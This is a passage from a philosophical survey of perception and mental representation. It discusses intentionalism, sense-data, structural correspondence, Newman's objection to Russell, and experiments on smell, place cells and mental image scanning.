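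Pautz has to accept, without further explanation, that representing purple in the right way lets someone know what purple is like. This may seem to leave the mystery unexplained, but he replies that Sethi has to accept the same about being acquainted with an instance of purple. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that his theory leaves something unexplained. Sethi makes another charge in *Defining sensory representation* (2024). Pautz needs a single relation that explains what an experience is like, gives the perceiver access to properties, and can hold even when nothing has those properties. Sethi argues that no relation could do all three.

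Pautz gives what may be the best argument for her side. Nothing can look both round and square to anyone. This is easy to explain if things can look a certain way only when the perceiver is aware of something that *is* that way, because nothing can be both round and square. But people can write and think about round squares, so if experience only represents, it is unclear why nobody could hallucinate one. Pautz considers the reply that human brains happen not to work like that, and that an alien's might. He rejects it because we seem able to know that such an experience is impossible without studying brains. He has no explanation of his own. He still prefers intentionalism on balance, because of the problems with sense-data, but says he is not totally confident.

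### Richer content, or a special way of representing

One intentionalist reply is that experiences have much more detailed content than beliefs. A thought about a triangle can leave open whether the triangle is equilateral and which way up it is, but someone who sees a triangle sees it with definite proportions and orientation. If experience also represents these details without concepts, it is not surprising that seeing a tomato differs from thinking about one.

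Boyd Millar (2025), in *The Argument from Imagination*, gives an example with hardly any detail. In bad light, a woman can make out only a small black dot in front of her. She closes her eyes and visualises the dot just as it looked. When the image has faded, she merely thinks that there is a small black dot in front of her. Millar stipulates that all three states represent exactly the same details. Yet seeing the dot and visualising it are alike in a way that thinking about it is not, so the difference seems to lie in *how* the states represent the dot. An intentionalist can doubt the stipulation, since the words "small black dot" don't convey the exact size and shade she saw. But she could presumably think of the dot as having that size and shade, and her thought would still not be like seeing it.

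The other reply is that perceiving is a special way of representing. People can believe, hope or imagine that there is a tomato on the table, and these are different ways of representing the same thing. An intentionalist can say that perceiving is another, and that it is the one that makes things seem immediately present. Millar agrees that this is uninformative, but he thinks that naive realists do no better. When they say that perception acquaints us with objects, they can explain "acquaints" only by pointing to the same immediate presence.

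Millar's own objection starts from imagination. When someone sees a book on a table, the book seems to be right there. When she visualises it, the book doesn't seem to be there, but she still pictures it in a concrete, visual way, which she need not do when she merely thinks about it. So seeing has both immediacy and what Millar calls presentational character, while visualising has only presentational character. If a special way of representing gives seeing both features, then visualising needs a different one that gives it only the second. The theory then has no single explanation of the presentational character that seeing and visualising share.

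Experimental evidence also suggests that visualising and seeing have something in common. Millar cites a study by Jelena Blanuša and Sunčica Zdravković of an illusion in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. People who only visualised the two lines made the same mistake, to the same degree, as people who looked at them.

This is a good objection to anyone who wants one explanation for both features, but it doesn't refute intentionalism. Perhaps seeing and visualising are two similar ways of representing, as hoping and wishing are. Millar replies that calling them similar only restates what he wants to explain.

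### Inner states with qualities of their own

Millar's solution is that seeing and visualising use the same kind of vehicle. According to his sensory vehicle theory, an experience has qualities such as "phenomenal redness", the quality shared by the experience of a red object in white light and that of a white object in red light. These qualities represent things much as words do when someone thinks in words. A person who silently says "that is square" is thinking *with* the words, not about them. Similarly, someone who sees a tomato represents it with phenomenal redness, but she isn't aware of phenomenal redness in the sense in which she is aware of the tomato.

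Millar explains immediacy by adding a second representation to the first. When someone sees a book, part of her experience represents the experience as a response to things around her now. That part is missing when she visualises the book. In a hallucination it is present but mistaken. Because it doesn't depend on her beliefs, the hallucinated book can seem to be right there even if she knows she is hallucinating.

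The theory explains what seeing has in common with visualising, but it does not satisfy Sethi. Phenomenal redness isn't the redness of tomatoes, so Millar still has to explain why phenomenal redness should make it seem that something *red* is present. He says it represents red and deliberately leaves open what makes it do so.

Wilfrid Sellars had a similar idea in the 1950s. He thought a person who sees a red triangle is in an inner sensory state that is neither red nor triangular, but has properties that are counterparts of redness and triangularity. These counterparts resemble and differ from one another much as colours and shapes do. In *The Multiple Contents of Experience*, Paul Coates defends Sellars's division of perceptual experience into a sensory state, which has the qualities present in consciousness, and an exercise of concepts, which is directed at the tomato. The sensory state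 causes and guides the exercise of concepts, but the perceiver doesn't have to notice the sensory state and infer from it that a tomato is there.

Coates uses this division against Michael Tye, who thinks that the redness someone is aware of belongs to the tomato's surface, and that she is aware of it because her experience has a certain content. Coates asks how having a content could bring a quality of an outside object into her consciousness. Pains and hallucinations show that brain activity is enough for qualities to be present to someone. Coates accepts that nobody knows how the brain does this, but he thinks Tye has to explain both this and how consciousness could reach out to the tomato. Tye can answer that consciousness doesn't literally reach anywhere, and that being aware of the tomato's redness just is representing it in the right way, but this leaves them disagreeing about whether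 representing can be enough.

Ned Block calls the qualities of the vehicle "mental paint". Harman had used the phrase for something he thought nobody could find in experience, but Block thinks mental paint exists. He uses the phrase for features of an experience that represent things and also affect what the experience is like. He supported the idea with experiments that Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues published in 2004. People looked at a central point while a cue drew their attention to one of two striped patches. An attended patch with 22 per cent contrast looked about the same as an unattended patch with 28 per cent. The same patch therefore looks different when someone attends to it, and Block argued that there is no reason to call one experience accurate and the other an illusion. If both are accurate, he thought, the difference must lie in the mental paint.

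An intentionalist can reply that experience represents contrast only roughly. Perhaps the patch looks to have a contrast of somewhere between 18 and 26 per cent in one case and between 20 and 30 per cent in the other. These contents differ, and both are accurate. (The ranges are invented, but nothing in the experiment rules out something like them.)

David Papineau separates feel from content more completely than any of these philosophers. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), he distinguishes the vehicle properties of an experience from its content properties. When someone seems to see a yellow ball, she is in a state with an intrinsic feel, which includes a property Papineau calls yellow\*. The state also represents a yellow ball, but only because states of that kind are connected with yellow balls in her surroundings. The feel does not depend on this connection. If a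 brain exactly like hers came into existence in a vat by cosmic accident, it would have all the same feelings but represent nothing.

Papineau's main argument starts from the fact that experiences have causes and effects. A pain, for example, can make someone shout. But representing, he says, is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, and such relations don't cause anything. He concludes that the feel of an experience cannot consist in what it represents. Alex Byrne objects that we seem to explain things by abstract objects all the time. For example, there were three bangs because the number of explosions was three. Papineau replies that the number contributes nothing to this explanation. There was an explosion, and another, and another, and these events caused the bangs.

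Papineau is probably right about the explosions, but his reply also suggests a way out for intentionalists. If people can use a number to describe events that aren't abstract, perhaps they can also use a proposition to describe a state that isn't abstract. Pautz says something like this. On his view, representing that something is round need not be a relation to any abstract object. Papineau then asks what it is, and Pautz answers that this sort of representing is basic. Papineau calls that answer "a kind of magic". This is a reasonable complaint about how little the theory explains, but it doesn't show that representing has no effects.

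Pautz thinks Papineau denies something obvious. Suppose someone hallucinates an orange moving to the right. Pautz thinks any correct account of what it is to have this experience must mention being round and moving to the right, just as any correct account of the Japanese flag must mention a circle. According to Papineau, the account need not mention these properties, since nothing in the experience is round and the experience represents roundness only because of its connections with the world.

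Papineau accepts that this is contrary to common sense, but he thinks common sense is unreliable here. When someone sees an orange to the left of a box, we are tempted to say that one part of her experience is to the left of another. If the box is also further away, we are much less tempted to say that one part of her experience is further away from her than another. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin held at arm's length that just covers it in one position will just cover it in the other. So the moon can't look bigger simply because it takes up a bigger part of an inner picture. These are good arguments against the view that experiences literally have shapes and sizes, but Pautz claims only that the experience represents them. It is still hard to believe that the brain in the vat has an experience that has no more to do with round things than with square ones.

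### Lee's new sense-data

Andrew Lee accepts that the vehicle determines how an experience feels, and argues that these vehicles should be called "sense-data". *A Theory of Sense-Data* defines sense-data as particular, private things that exist in a mental space and have all the properties they appear to have. On this theory, to have a perceptual experience is to be acquainted with sense-data, which make the experience feel as it does. This is close to the classical theory, but Lee rejects three claims that most philosophers now associate with it: that sense-data are non-physical, that they have the same kinds of qualities as ordinary objects, and that they are what we perceive.

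Lee uses a star to mark the qualities of sense-data. Tomatoes are red, but the sense-data with which people see them are red★, and redness★ is a different kind of quality from redness. The Phenomenal Principle is therefore false, and Lee replaces it with the principle that if something appears F to a person, she is aware of something that is F★. Someone who hallucinates a red tomato is aware of something red★, so there need not be a red thing in her brain or in the room. A surgeon who opened her skull would not see the redness★, just as he would not see her pain.

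According to Lee, sense-data are neural states to which a person has access from the inside. The obvious objection is that it sounds absurd to say that a red★ thing is in the parietal lobe or fires at a certain rate. Lee mentions two possible answers without choosing between them. The first is that being red★ is a neural property, and seems different only because we know of it in two ways. The second is that neuroscience describes only what neural states do and how they are arranged, while redness★ is part of what they are like in themselves. Many philosophers already give one of these answers about conscious experience in general, so Lee's theory adds no new difficulty here.

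Sense-data don't *appear* to be neural states, but this is consistent with Lee's definition, under which they have all the properties they appear to have and can have others as well. They can also be in two kinds of space at once. A bishop on a chessboard is on a certain square and also somewhere in the house. If someone carries the board into the kitchen, the bishop moves within the house but stays on the same square. Similarly, a sense-datum can be on the left of someone's visual field and also inside her head. It is private because only she has access to it from the inside, although a neuroscientist can examine the same state with a scanner.

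The third difference matters most for the mediation argument. On Lee's view, we perceive *with* sense-data but do not perceive them. Someone looking at a tomato attends to the tomato. She is also aware of her sense-datum, but usually only as someone absorbed in a photograph of a street is aware of the photograph. The comparison is imperfect because we see photographs, whereas Lee denies that we see sense-data. Lee also thinks the familiar worry about a veil between us and the world is exaggerated. The pixels on a screen come between a viewer and the penguins in a documentary, but the viewer also learns about penguins through them.

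Lee can accept the first half of the mediation argument as well as the second, since a red★ vehicle isn't red. The perceiver can learn about the tomato without first learning about the vehicle, because Lee does not assume that being acquainted with a sense-datum is enough for knowing anything about it. Lee adds that the perceiver is still aware of the vehicle, and that its qualities make the experience feel as it does. The mediation argument doesn't rule this out, because it opposes a different argument for sense-data from Lee's, which starts from the premise that every experience presents a person with some particular thing that exists.

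But Lee's theory also gives up much of what made sense-data attractive. Broad wanted something elliptical before the mind to explain why the penny looks elliptical, but Lee's sense-datum is only elliptical★. Lee has to add that it represents an ellipse to explain why the penny looks *elliptical*, and he takes no position on what gives it that content. Sethi's objection to inner qualities that are not colours applies here as well. Lee also can't simply borrow the explanation of why nothing looks both round and square. Perhaps nothing can be both round★ and square★, but that would need its own argument.

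Pautz has three objections to neural sense-data, though he aims them at a bolder theory than Lee's, on which a pattern in the brain really is orange and round in the way an orange looks. First, he argues that neural properties leave out the roundness that belongs in any account of the experience, which Lee, like Papineau, will have to deny. Brian Cutter suggests in *Illusion, delusion, and neural sense data* (2024) that Pautz can't rely on this argument if the shapes we experience don't exist outside the mind, a possibility Pautz takes seriously. Pautz's second objection is that things seen from the corner of the eye look imprecise, but a neural state isn't imprecise. Lee has a good answer. An impressionist painting can leave it unclear what the scene was like, even though it's clear where the paint is.

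Pautz's third objection is that red can't be a neural pattern. No series of tiny changes in quality leads from red to a sound, because anything as similar as possible to a colour is another colour. But a long enough series of tiny changes would turn the neural pattern for red into the neural pattern for middle C, since both are patterns of activity in neurons. Pautz credits Papineau with the reply that a believer in neural sense-data could reject the claim about colours, because if red and middle C are neural patterns, a series of tiny changes that connects the patterns also connects the colour with the sound. Pautz answers that the claim about colours is obviously true, whereas the theory of neural sense-data is speculative. Lee can avoid the problem by saying that redness★ is not a neural property, even though the thing that has it is a neural state. That is coherent, but it means accepting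 qualities that neuroscience does not describe.

### Why limonene smells of citrus

These arguments rely heavily on what seems obvious to the people who make them. Pautz also has empirical evidence, which suggests that how things feel depends more on the brain than on the object. In *Naïve Realism and the Science of Sensory Consciousness*, he compares three chemicals. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, while R-carvone smells of mint. Yet R-limonene is, if anything, more like R-carvone in structure than it is like citral.

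In 2009, Howard and colleagues used brain scans to record how the posterior piriform cortex, a region that processes smell, responded to these and other odours. They made one map on which similar patterns of activity lay close together, and another of how similar the odours smelled. The two maps closely overlapped. The response to R-limonene was more like the response to citral than the response to R-carvone, just as R-limonene smells more like citral than R-carvone.

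Pautz imagines a twin who evolved differently from us. The twin's nose detects R-limonene just as ours do, but the twin's brain responds to it much as it responds to R-carvone, and the twin sorts it with the minty things. Pautz thinks R-limonene would obviously smell minty to the twin. But if a smell is an objective quality of the gas, and the brain only puts us in touch with it, then the twin should smell the same citrus quality that we do, just as a mercury thermometer and an electric one can register the same temperature by different means. Naive realists who accept this account of smell seem committed to the wrong answer, and so do intentionalists who think that an experience represents whatever quality normally causes it.

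Pautz credits John Campbell with the reply that very different structures often produce the same property. Chairs can be made of wood or steel, and likewise two very different molecules could both have a citrus smell. Pautz answers that this is only half of what needs explaining. On the theory, two rather similar molecules must also have very different smells, and the order of similarity among the smells must reverse the order among the molecules. Bill Brewer suggested to him that small differences sometimes make a large difference to something else. Slapping someone is physically much like giving him a high five, but morally quite different. Pautz replies that the two acts are not so similar once we include what the person intends and how the other person feels about it.

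A naive realist could instead say that the gas has both a citrus smell and a minty smell, and that each brain picks out one of them. This is coherent, and it gives the right answer about the twin. But it requires every gas to have a great many smells that nobody has ever smelled, and the naive realist would need to explain why a brain's response picks out one smell rather than another.

The evidence is a little weaker than Pautz makes it sound. He says that similarity in the brain perfectly predicted similarity in smell, whereas Howard and colleagues reported a close overlap. His claim that nothing else is known to predict it is also out of date. In 2023, a team that included Joel Mainland and Alexander Wiltschko published a neural network that predicts from a molecule's structure how people will describe its smell, and it did about as well as a typical member of a trained panel. So there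 is more order in the chemistry than Pautz supposed. However, the network was trained on people's descriptions of smells, so it may have found the molecular features that human noses respond to. That would not show that the smells were in the molecules before anyone could smell them.

Even if Pautz is right about smell, it doesn't follow that the feel of an experience depends on the vehicle's own qualities in the way Lee and Papineau think. Pautz is an intentionalist. He thinks that the brain's response determines which smell a person *represents*, and that nothing outside her has that smell. He would say the twin's experience of R-limonene feels different because it has a different content, whereas Lee would say it's because the twin has a different sense-datum. Both views predict the same scans and the same sorting, so the experiment can't decide between them. It counts only against theories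 on which the feel depends on the object alone. Pautz also allows that the evidence is roughly neutral for shape and size, where similarity in experience often follows similarity in the objects.

The two views differ over creatures that represent the same things we do by different means. Pautz mentions a Martian who looks at the same blue ball as a human but whose internal state is very different. If the feel depends only on content, and both represent the same blue, then the ball looks the same to both. If it depends on the vehicle, the ball may look different to the Martian. In that case, a machine could also represent the ball's colour just as a person does and have a different experience, or none. How likely this is depends on which features of the vehicle matter. Lee describes sense-data as neural states, but adds that the theory would work just as well with functional states, which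 are defined by what they do and might occur in something other than a brain.

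## Whether a representation must share the structure of its object

Sellars thought that the inner state of someone who sees red isn't red, but that such states resemble and differ from one another much as the colours do. Many philosophers and psychologists have wanted to keep at least this much likeness between representations and their objects. They find it hard to see why a state should represent a tomato rather than something else if it isn't like a tomato in any way. Durand had the same worry when he asked what makes an unseen species of cats represent cats and not dogs.

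### Berkeley's likeness principle

In 1710 George Berkeley used likeness to argue that there are no material objects. His opponents held that ideas in the mind are copies of things outside it. Berkeley replied in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", and that only another colour or shape can be like a colour or shape. If people can perceive the things outside the mind, he argued, then those things are ideas too. If people can't perceive them, then saying that ideas resemble them amounts to saying that a colour is like something invisible.

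Some of these opponents accepted that ideas of colours, sounds and tastes resemble nothing in matter, but made an exception for shape and motion. Berkeley answered that shape and motion are ideas as well, so the principle covers them. He added that a thing's shape looks different from different places, so the appearances can't be images of one fixed shape. He conceded that this argument mainly shows that we don't learn from the senses which shape is the true one.

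Berkeley relies on the likeness principle but gives hardly any argument for it. West (2021), in *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?*, notes that even critics who rejected his conclusion, such as Thomas Reid, accepted the principle. Kenneth Winkler finds a defence of it in Berkeley's private notebooks: nobody can say that two things are alike until someone has compared them, and the mind can compare only its own ideas. But this also assumes that things can't be alike if nobody could find out that they are, which few people would grant. On West's own reading, an idea could resemble something other than an idea only if it had an intrinsic property that nobody can conceive, and Berkeley thought that ideas have no such hidden properties.

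Even if the principle is true, it refutes Berkeley's opponents only if ideas represent things by resembling them, and according to the mediation argument they do not. Someone who thinks representation does require likeness can reply instead that things can be alike without sharing any intrinsic property. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) gives an example in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. A diagram has a dot for each person in a group, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people know each other. The diagram is like the group in one respect, although dots are not like people and a line is not like knowing someone. Berkeley could say that we perceive both people and dots, but the likeness consists only in which pairs are connected, so it is hard to see why it should hold only between things we perceive.

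### Goodman on resemblance

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that pictures represent by resembling their subjects. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke resembles the portrait to the same degree. Yet the Duke doesn't represent the portrait. The lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* also record Goodman's remark that paintings resemble other paintings more than things in the world. A painting of a castle, for example, is flat and covered in paint, like other paintings and unlike castles. Goodman concluded that no degree of resemblance is enough to make one thing represent another.

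The argument from symmetry shows that resemblance isn't sufficient for representation, but it doesn't show that resemblance is unnecessary. An asymmetric relation can require a symmetric one, as being someone's older sister requires being their sibling. Representation might likewise require resemblance plus something that gives it a direction.

Goodman had a separate reason for thinking resemblance unnecessary, which was that almost anything can stand for anything else if people use it that way. A general explaining a battle over dinner can use the salt cellar to stand for a regiment and the pepper pot for the enemy. This works because the people at the table agree on what the objects stand for, but nobody makes such an agreement about brain states. Even at the table, the arrangement of the objects usually matters. If the general puts the salt to the left of the pepper, his guests will assume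 the regiment was to the left of the enemy.

### From shared qualities to shared relations

The psychologist Kenneth Craik built a theory of thinking on likeness of this kind in a 1943 book, which Farnam Street's *The Nature of Explanation* quotes at length. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold without having a bridge in his head, and reach much the same result as if he had built and tested it. Craik thought the engineer does this by translating the physical process into words, numbers or other symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into an action or a prediction. Some machines do the same, and one of Craik's examples was the tide predictor that Lord Kelvin designed in the 1870s.

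The height of the tide at a port is roughly the sum of many regular oscillations. One, due to the moon, repeats about every 12.4 hours, and another, due to the sun, repeats every 12 hours. For each oscillation, Kelvin's machine has a wheel that moves a pulley up and down at the right relative speed. One cord runs over and under all the pulleys, so its free end moves in proportion to the sum of their movements, and a pen draws the result. Suppose the moon's oscillation raises the water by up to 2 metres and the sun's by up to 0.7 metres. When the two are in step, high tide is 2.7 metres above the average level. About a week later they are opposed, and high tide is 1.3 metres above it. The machine reproduces these heights in proportion if the moon's pulley moves 20 millimetres each way and the sun's moves 7.

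Craik said that a tide-predicting machine has a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, by which he meant only that it works in the same way in the respects that matter. It isn't wet and doesn't look like the sea. Its pen and the water both go up and down, but a digital computer can add the same oscillations without moving. Craik hypothesized that the brain also contains working models, which let an animal try out possible actions and choose the best before it acts.

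In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this kind of likeness a "second-order isomorphism". An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that preserves structure. A first-order isomorphism would hold between an object and the state that represents it, so the state for a square would be square. Shepard and Chipman proposed comparing the relations among objects with the relations among the states. The state for a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. *Renewing the respect for similarity* objects that first-order copies merely postpone the problem, much as Descartes objected to pictures in the brain.

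A mapping from shapes to internal states can preserve the similarities among the shapes to different degrees. At a minimum, different shapes produce different states, which lets a system tell familiar shapes apart but doesn't help it with new ones. If the most similar shapes also produce the closest states, the system can treat a new shape as it treats the nearest familiar one. A mapping may also preserve the order of all the similarities, from the most similar pair of shapes to the least similar. With enough shapes, this order alone nearly determines how they are arranged relative to one another.

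### Three towns and three activations

The general notion is structural correspondence. Let *W* be a set of things in the world with a relation *R* among them, and let *V* be a set of vehicles with a relation *S* among them. A one-to-one mapping *f* that pairs each member of *W* with a member of *V*, leaving none over, is a structural correspondence if, for all *x* and *y* in *W*,

*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

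*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) emphasises that *R* and *S* can be quite different relations. In Newman's diagram, *R* is knowing someone and *S* is being joined by a line. Real cases are usually looser than the definition, because a map or a brain preserves only some relations, and only approximately.

Suppose a small network has an activation of two numbers for each of three towns: (0, 0) for Ashby, (6, 0) for Barton and (0, 8) for Corley.

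| Pair | Distance between the towns | Distance between the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby and Barton | 3 km | 6 |
| Ashby and Corley | 4 km | 8 |
| Barton and Corley | 5 km | √(6² + 8²) = 10 |

The distance between two activations is always twice the number of kilometres between the towns they represent, so the ratios match. But nothing in the network is measured in kilometres, and the chips that store the numbers could be anywhere. The match also depends on which activation represents which town. If Barton and Corley exchanged activations, Ashby's activation would be closer to Corley's than to Barton's, although Ashby is closer to Barton.

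The correspondence also leaves out whether someone walking from Ashby to Barton has Corley on her left or her right, because the distances would be the same in a mirror image of the region.

### Newman's objection

Newman's diagram comes from an attack on a view that Bertrand Russell defended in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that people know the qualities of their own percepts but can know only the structure of the world outside. Someone who hears a series of notes can infer that their causes also form a series in some respect, but not what those causes are like. Newman compared knowledge of structure to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. He found Russell's view attractive and had helped him with two chapters of the book, but he argued that someone who knew only the world's structure would know almost nothing about it.

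His reason was that any collection of things has every structure that its number of members allows. We could call a teaspoon "linked" to the Eiffel Tower and to last night's thunderstorm, and say that the tower and the storm are not linked. If two towns count as linked when they are less than 4.5 kilometres apart, the three towns have the same structure, with Ashby in the place of the spoon. We can also assign the numbers 3, 4 and 5 to the three pairs of objects, so that their ratios match those of the distances between the towns. So someone who says only that *some* relation gives three objects this structure has told us only that there are three of them.

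Newman called relations like "linked", which are only lists of pairs, "fictitious", but he showed that genuine relations can connect the same things, so rejecting "linked" as unreal does not answer his objection. If we name the spoon *a*, the tower *β* and the storm *γ*, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between the spoon and each of the others, but not between the tower and the storm. This relation is trivial, but it is more than a list. To exclude it, Russell would have had to say which relations are important. He couldn't, because all he claimed to know about the relations among unperceived things was which things they connect.

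Russell accepted the objection. *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness 2012) transcribes a letter of 24 April 1928 in which Russell tells Newman that his own claims about structure were "either false or trivial" and that he is somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. He explained that he had always assumed that the events people perceive are continuous in space and time with the events they don't, an assumption that goes beyond structure.

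Theories of representation are in a better position than Russell was, because we know a good deal about towns and activations besides their structure. The claim that the distances between these activations are proportional to the distances between these towns is about two definite relations, and most sets of three activations would not satisfy it. Newman accepted that a claim about structure can be important if it concerns a definite relation.

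The difficulty returns when we ask why these two relations count rather than others, since whoever drew up the table chose them. The same activations stand in countless other relations, and their distances match the sides of a carpenter's wooden triangle (30, 40 and 50 centimetres) as well as they match the towns. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* makes a similar complaint about neuroscience, that a patient researcher can find a mapping between any two patterns. Chance matches are also a practical problem. According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gröger and colleagues proved that chance matches increase as artificial networks grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between different networks disappeared.

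### Using the correspondence

The usual repair is to require that the system exploit the correspondence, that is, use it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. Williams attributes this approach to Nicholas Shea and to Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, among others, and uses Shea's work to divide the requirement into two conditions.

Williams's condition of causal sensitivity requires that later processing respond to the relation among the vehicles. In Shea's example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and a person's neurons may be paired with things around her so that the differences in hue match some relation among those things. The hues still don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain responds to the hues. Success relevance requires that the system's success depend on how closely the correspondence holds. Williams imagines that distances among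 patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its own patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches its food.

Suppose the network with the three activations plans a route for a van that starts at Barton and has to visit the other two towns. It adds up the distances between activations and picks the order with the smaller total. Going to Ashby first gives 6 + 8 = 14 and going to Corley first gives 10 + 8 = 18, so the van goes to Ashby first and travels 7 kilometres instead of 9. If an engineer changes Corley's activation to (3, 4), the totals become 6 + 5 = 11 and 5 + 5 = 10, so the van goes to Corley first and travels the longer way. The network succeeds because the distances between its activations correspond to the distances between the towns,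 and it fails when that correspondence is damaged. Doubling every activation would not change the route, because the choice depends only on the ratios of the distances.

Exploitation rules out most of the rivals, because the network doesn't respond to alphabets and sawing a corner off the carpenter's triangle wouldn't affect the van. It also gives representation the direction that Goodman found missing from resemblance, since the network uses its activations to get a van round the towns, but the towns don't use anything.

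Some rival accounts of what the activations represent are harder to rule out. If bus fares in the region are proportional to distance, the activations match the fares too. In a network that finds cheap bus journeys, the match with the fares explains the network's success, and the match with the distances is a by-product. An experimenter could tell which match matters only by changing a fare without moving a town, or by finding a case where fare and distance are already out of proportion. Williams raises the same doubt about language models, whose activations for colour words might match the colours only because they match how people use the words.

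Preserving structure doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states still carry as much information about the scene as before, and flipping an image preserves all the distances within it. Her mistake lies in the relation between the image and her reaching. A structural theorist can accommodate this by including the positions of things relative to her body in the structure, but must then consider how she uses her visual states as well as how they relate to one another.

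### Place cells and route-finding

The best-known biological case is in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular location. As Williams explains, cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections and tend to be active together. Nearness between places therefore corresponds to strength of connection between cells. The cells for neighbouring places don't have to lie side by side in the brain.

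A rat could use place cells without using this correspondence. If one cell is active in the corner where the rat usually finds food, its activity could cause the rat to stop and look. The cell would have this effect equally well if its connections to other place cells were scrambled.

In several models of how mammals plan routes, place cells work "offline", when they are not just responding to where the animal is. In a simple version, activity starts in the cell for the rat's current position and spreads along the strong connections until it reaches the cell for the goal. The shortest chain of connections then gives the shortest route. If the connections didn't match the layout of the maze, the rat would take a longer path or run into a wall. A rat that plans this way exploits the correspondence between the connections and the maze, and on Shea's account this helps to explain why its place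 cells represent places. But these models are hypotheses, and the evidence that the correspondence exists is stronger than the evidence that rats use it to plan.

### Signs that share no structure

Most words do not resemble what they mean. The word "red" is closer in spelling to "rod" than to "orange", although the colour red is more like orange. Helmholtz required only that similar objects in similar circumstances produce similar signs. Philosophers who favour structural correspondence disagree about how to treat signs such as words. Some think that only correspondence can make a state a representation, a view that Williams, following Nirshberg, calls strong structuralism. Moderate structuralists accept that a state can also become a representation in other ways.

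One alternative, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. For example, when a small dark thing flies past a frog, a state occurs in the frog's brain that makes it shoot out its tongue. Frogs have this state because such things have usually been flies. The state can be mistaken, as when a speck of dirt drifts by, and it represents without anyone having to interpret it. A structuralist could reply that the state corresponds to the fly because each is either present or absent. But by Newman's argument, this correspondence means only that there are two possibilities on each side.

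A strong structuralist can instead deny that the frog's state is a representation and call it a switch. This reply has some plausibility, since a mousetrap can also go off when there is no mouse, and few people think that its spring represents mice. But the mousetrap shows only that some switches represent nothing, not that they fail to represent because they lack a shared structure. The frog's state may represent flies because of its history and the way the rest of the brain uses it.

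Even if arbitrary signs can represent, a structured representation can cover the same cases with much less stored information. Suppose another van company uses a list instead of a network. The list pairs an arbitrary code for each possible job with the best order of towns. It works just as well for the jobs it includes. But with ten towns, a job can start at any of them and include one or more of the other nine, so the list needs 10 × 511 = 5,110 entries. The network needs only two numbers for each town, or 20 in all, if the roads are straight. Adding an eleventh town requires two more numbers in the network and 6,143 more entries in the list, each of which somebody has to work out.

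In an intermediate case, a program could store the names of the towns with a table of the distances between them, and add up the distances for each journey. The name "Ashby" has nothing in common with the town, and the numeral "4" isn't longer than the numeral "3". But when the program adds the numbers for the parts of a journey, the total corresponds to the length of the whole. So signs that individually share nothing with their objects can still have a structure in the way a system combines them. Likewise, the tomato sorter's binary string for 200 has fewer 1s than its string for 30, but the program treats 200 as the larger number.

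A representation therefore need not share the structure of its object. A state that only has to trigger one response can do without shared structure. Shared structure becomes important when a system has to plan, compare things or deal with new cases, and it may then lie in the vehicles or in how the system combines them. It helps determine what the vehicles represent only if the system's success depends on it.

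Sharing a structure is much less than Berkeley's opponents claimed when they said ideas are copies of things. The states of a person who looks at a red, an orange and a yellow tomato can be related to one another as the three colours are, without any of the states being coloured. The structure may not even match anything in the objects. In the smell experiment that Pautz discusses, the patterns of brain activity closely matched the similarities among the smells but not those among the molecules.

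Relations are also what Newman's blind man could learn from a description. Someone could tell him that orange lies between red and yellow, and which pairs of colours look most alike, and he still wouldn't know what red looks like. If a person's visual states shared only structure with colours, that structure would help to explain how she sorts and compares tomatoes but leave open why a ripe one looks red to her in the particular way it does.

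## Experiments on mental images, brain maps and perceived time

Nobody expects part of a person's brain to turn red when they look at a tomato. But active neurons do lie certain distances apart and fire in a certain order, so the brain could use those distances to represent distances and that order to represent order. If it had to, the first half of the mediation argument would fail for distance and order, since it implies that a state can represent either without having it. The second half makes a separate claim, that a person can learn from such a state without being aware of it, and fewer experiments bear on it.

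### Scanning an imagined map

Someone picturing her kitchen may feel that she can look across it from the sink to the door. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) measured how long it takes to look across a mental image. In their best-known experiment, eleven students learned a map of an invented island showing seven things, including a hut, a well and a lake. They drew the locations from memory, compared their drawings with the map, and tried again until every location was within 6.4 millimetres of its correct position.

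The experimenters then took the map away. On each trial, a student pictured the whole island and focused on one object, then a recorded voice named a second. If the second object was on the map, she imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The seven objects make 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. The average time for a pair rose almost linearly with the distance between the two objects on the real map. The correlation was 0.97, so distance accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in these averages.

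Two other results count against the possibility that the students had only a mental list of the objects and took longer to reach items further down it. When people pictured a row of three letters, they took longer to reach a more distant letter even if no other letter lay in between. When a new group of students pictured the island but could decide in any way they liked whether the second object was on it, the correlation between distance and time fell to 0.09. A further group zoomed in on the first object until it filled the image, and answered only when they could "see" the second. Nobody mentioned a speck to them, but the correlation was still 0.89.

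Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images preserve distances, but they say in a footnote that images have no physical size. Kosslyn later compared an image to an array in a computer. The computer may store the values for neighbouring points in different parts of its memory, as long as the program treats those points as neighbours. So even on this theory, two things ten centimetres apart on the map need not correspond to anything ten centimetres apart in the head.

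### What people know about looking

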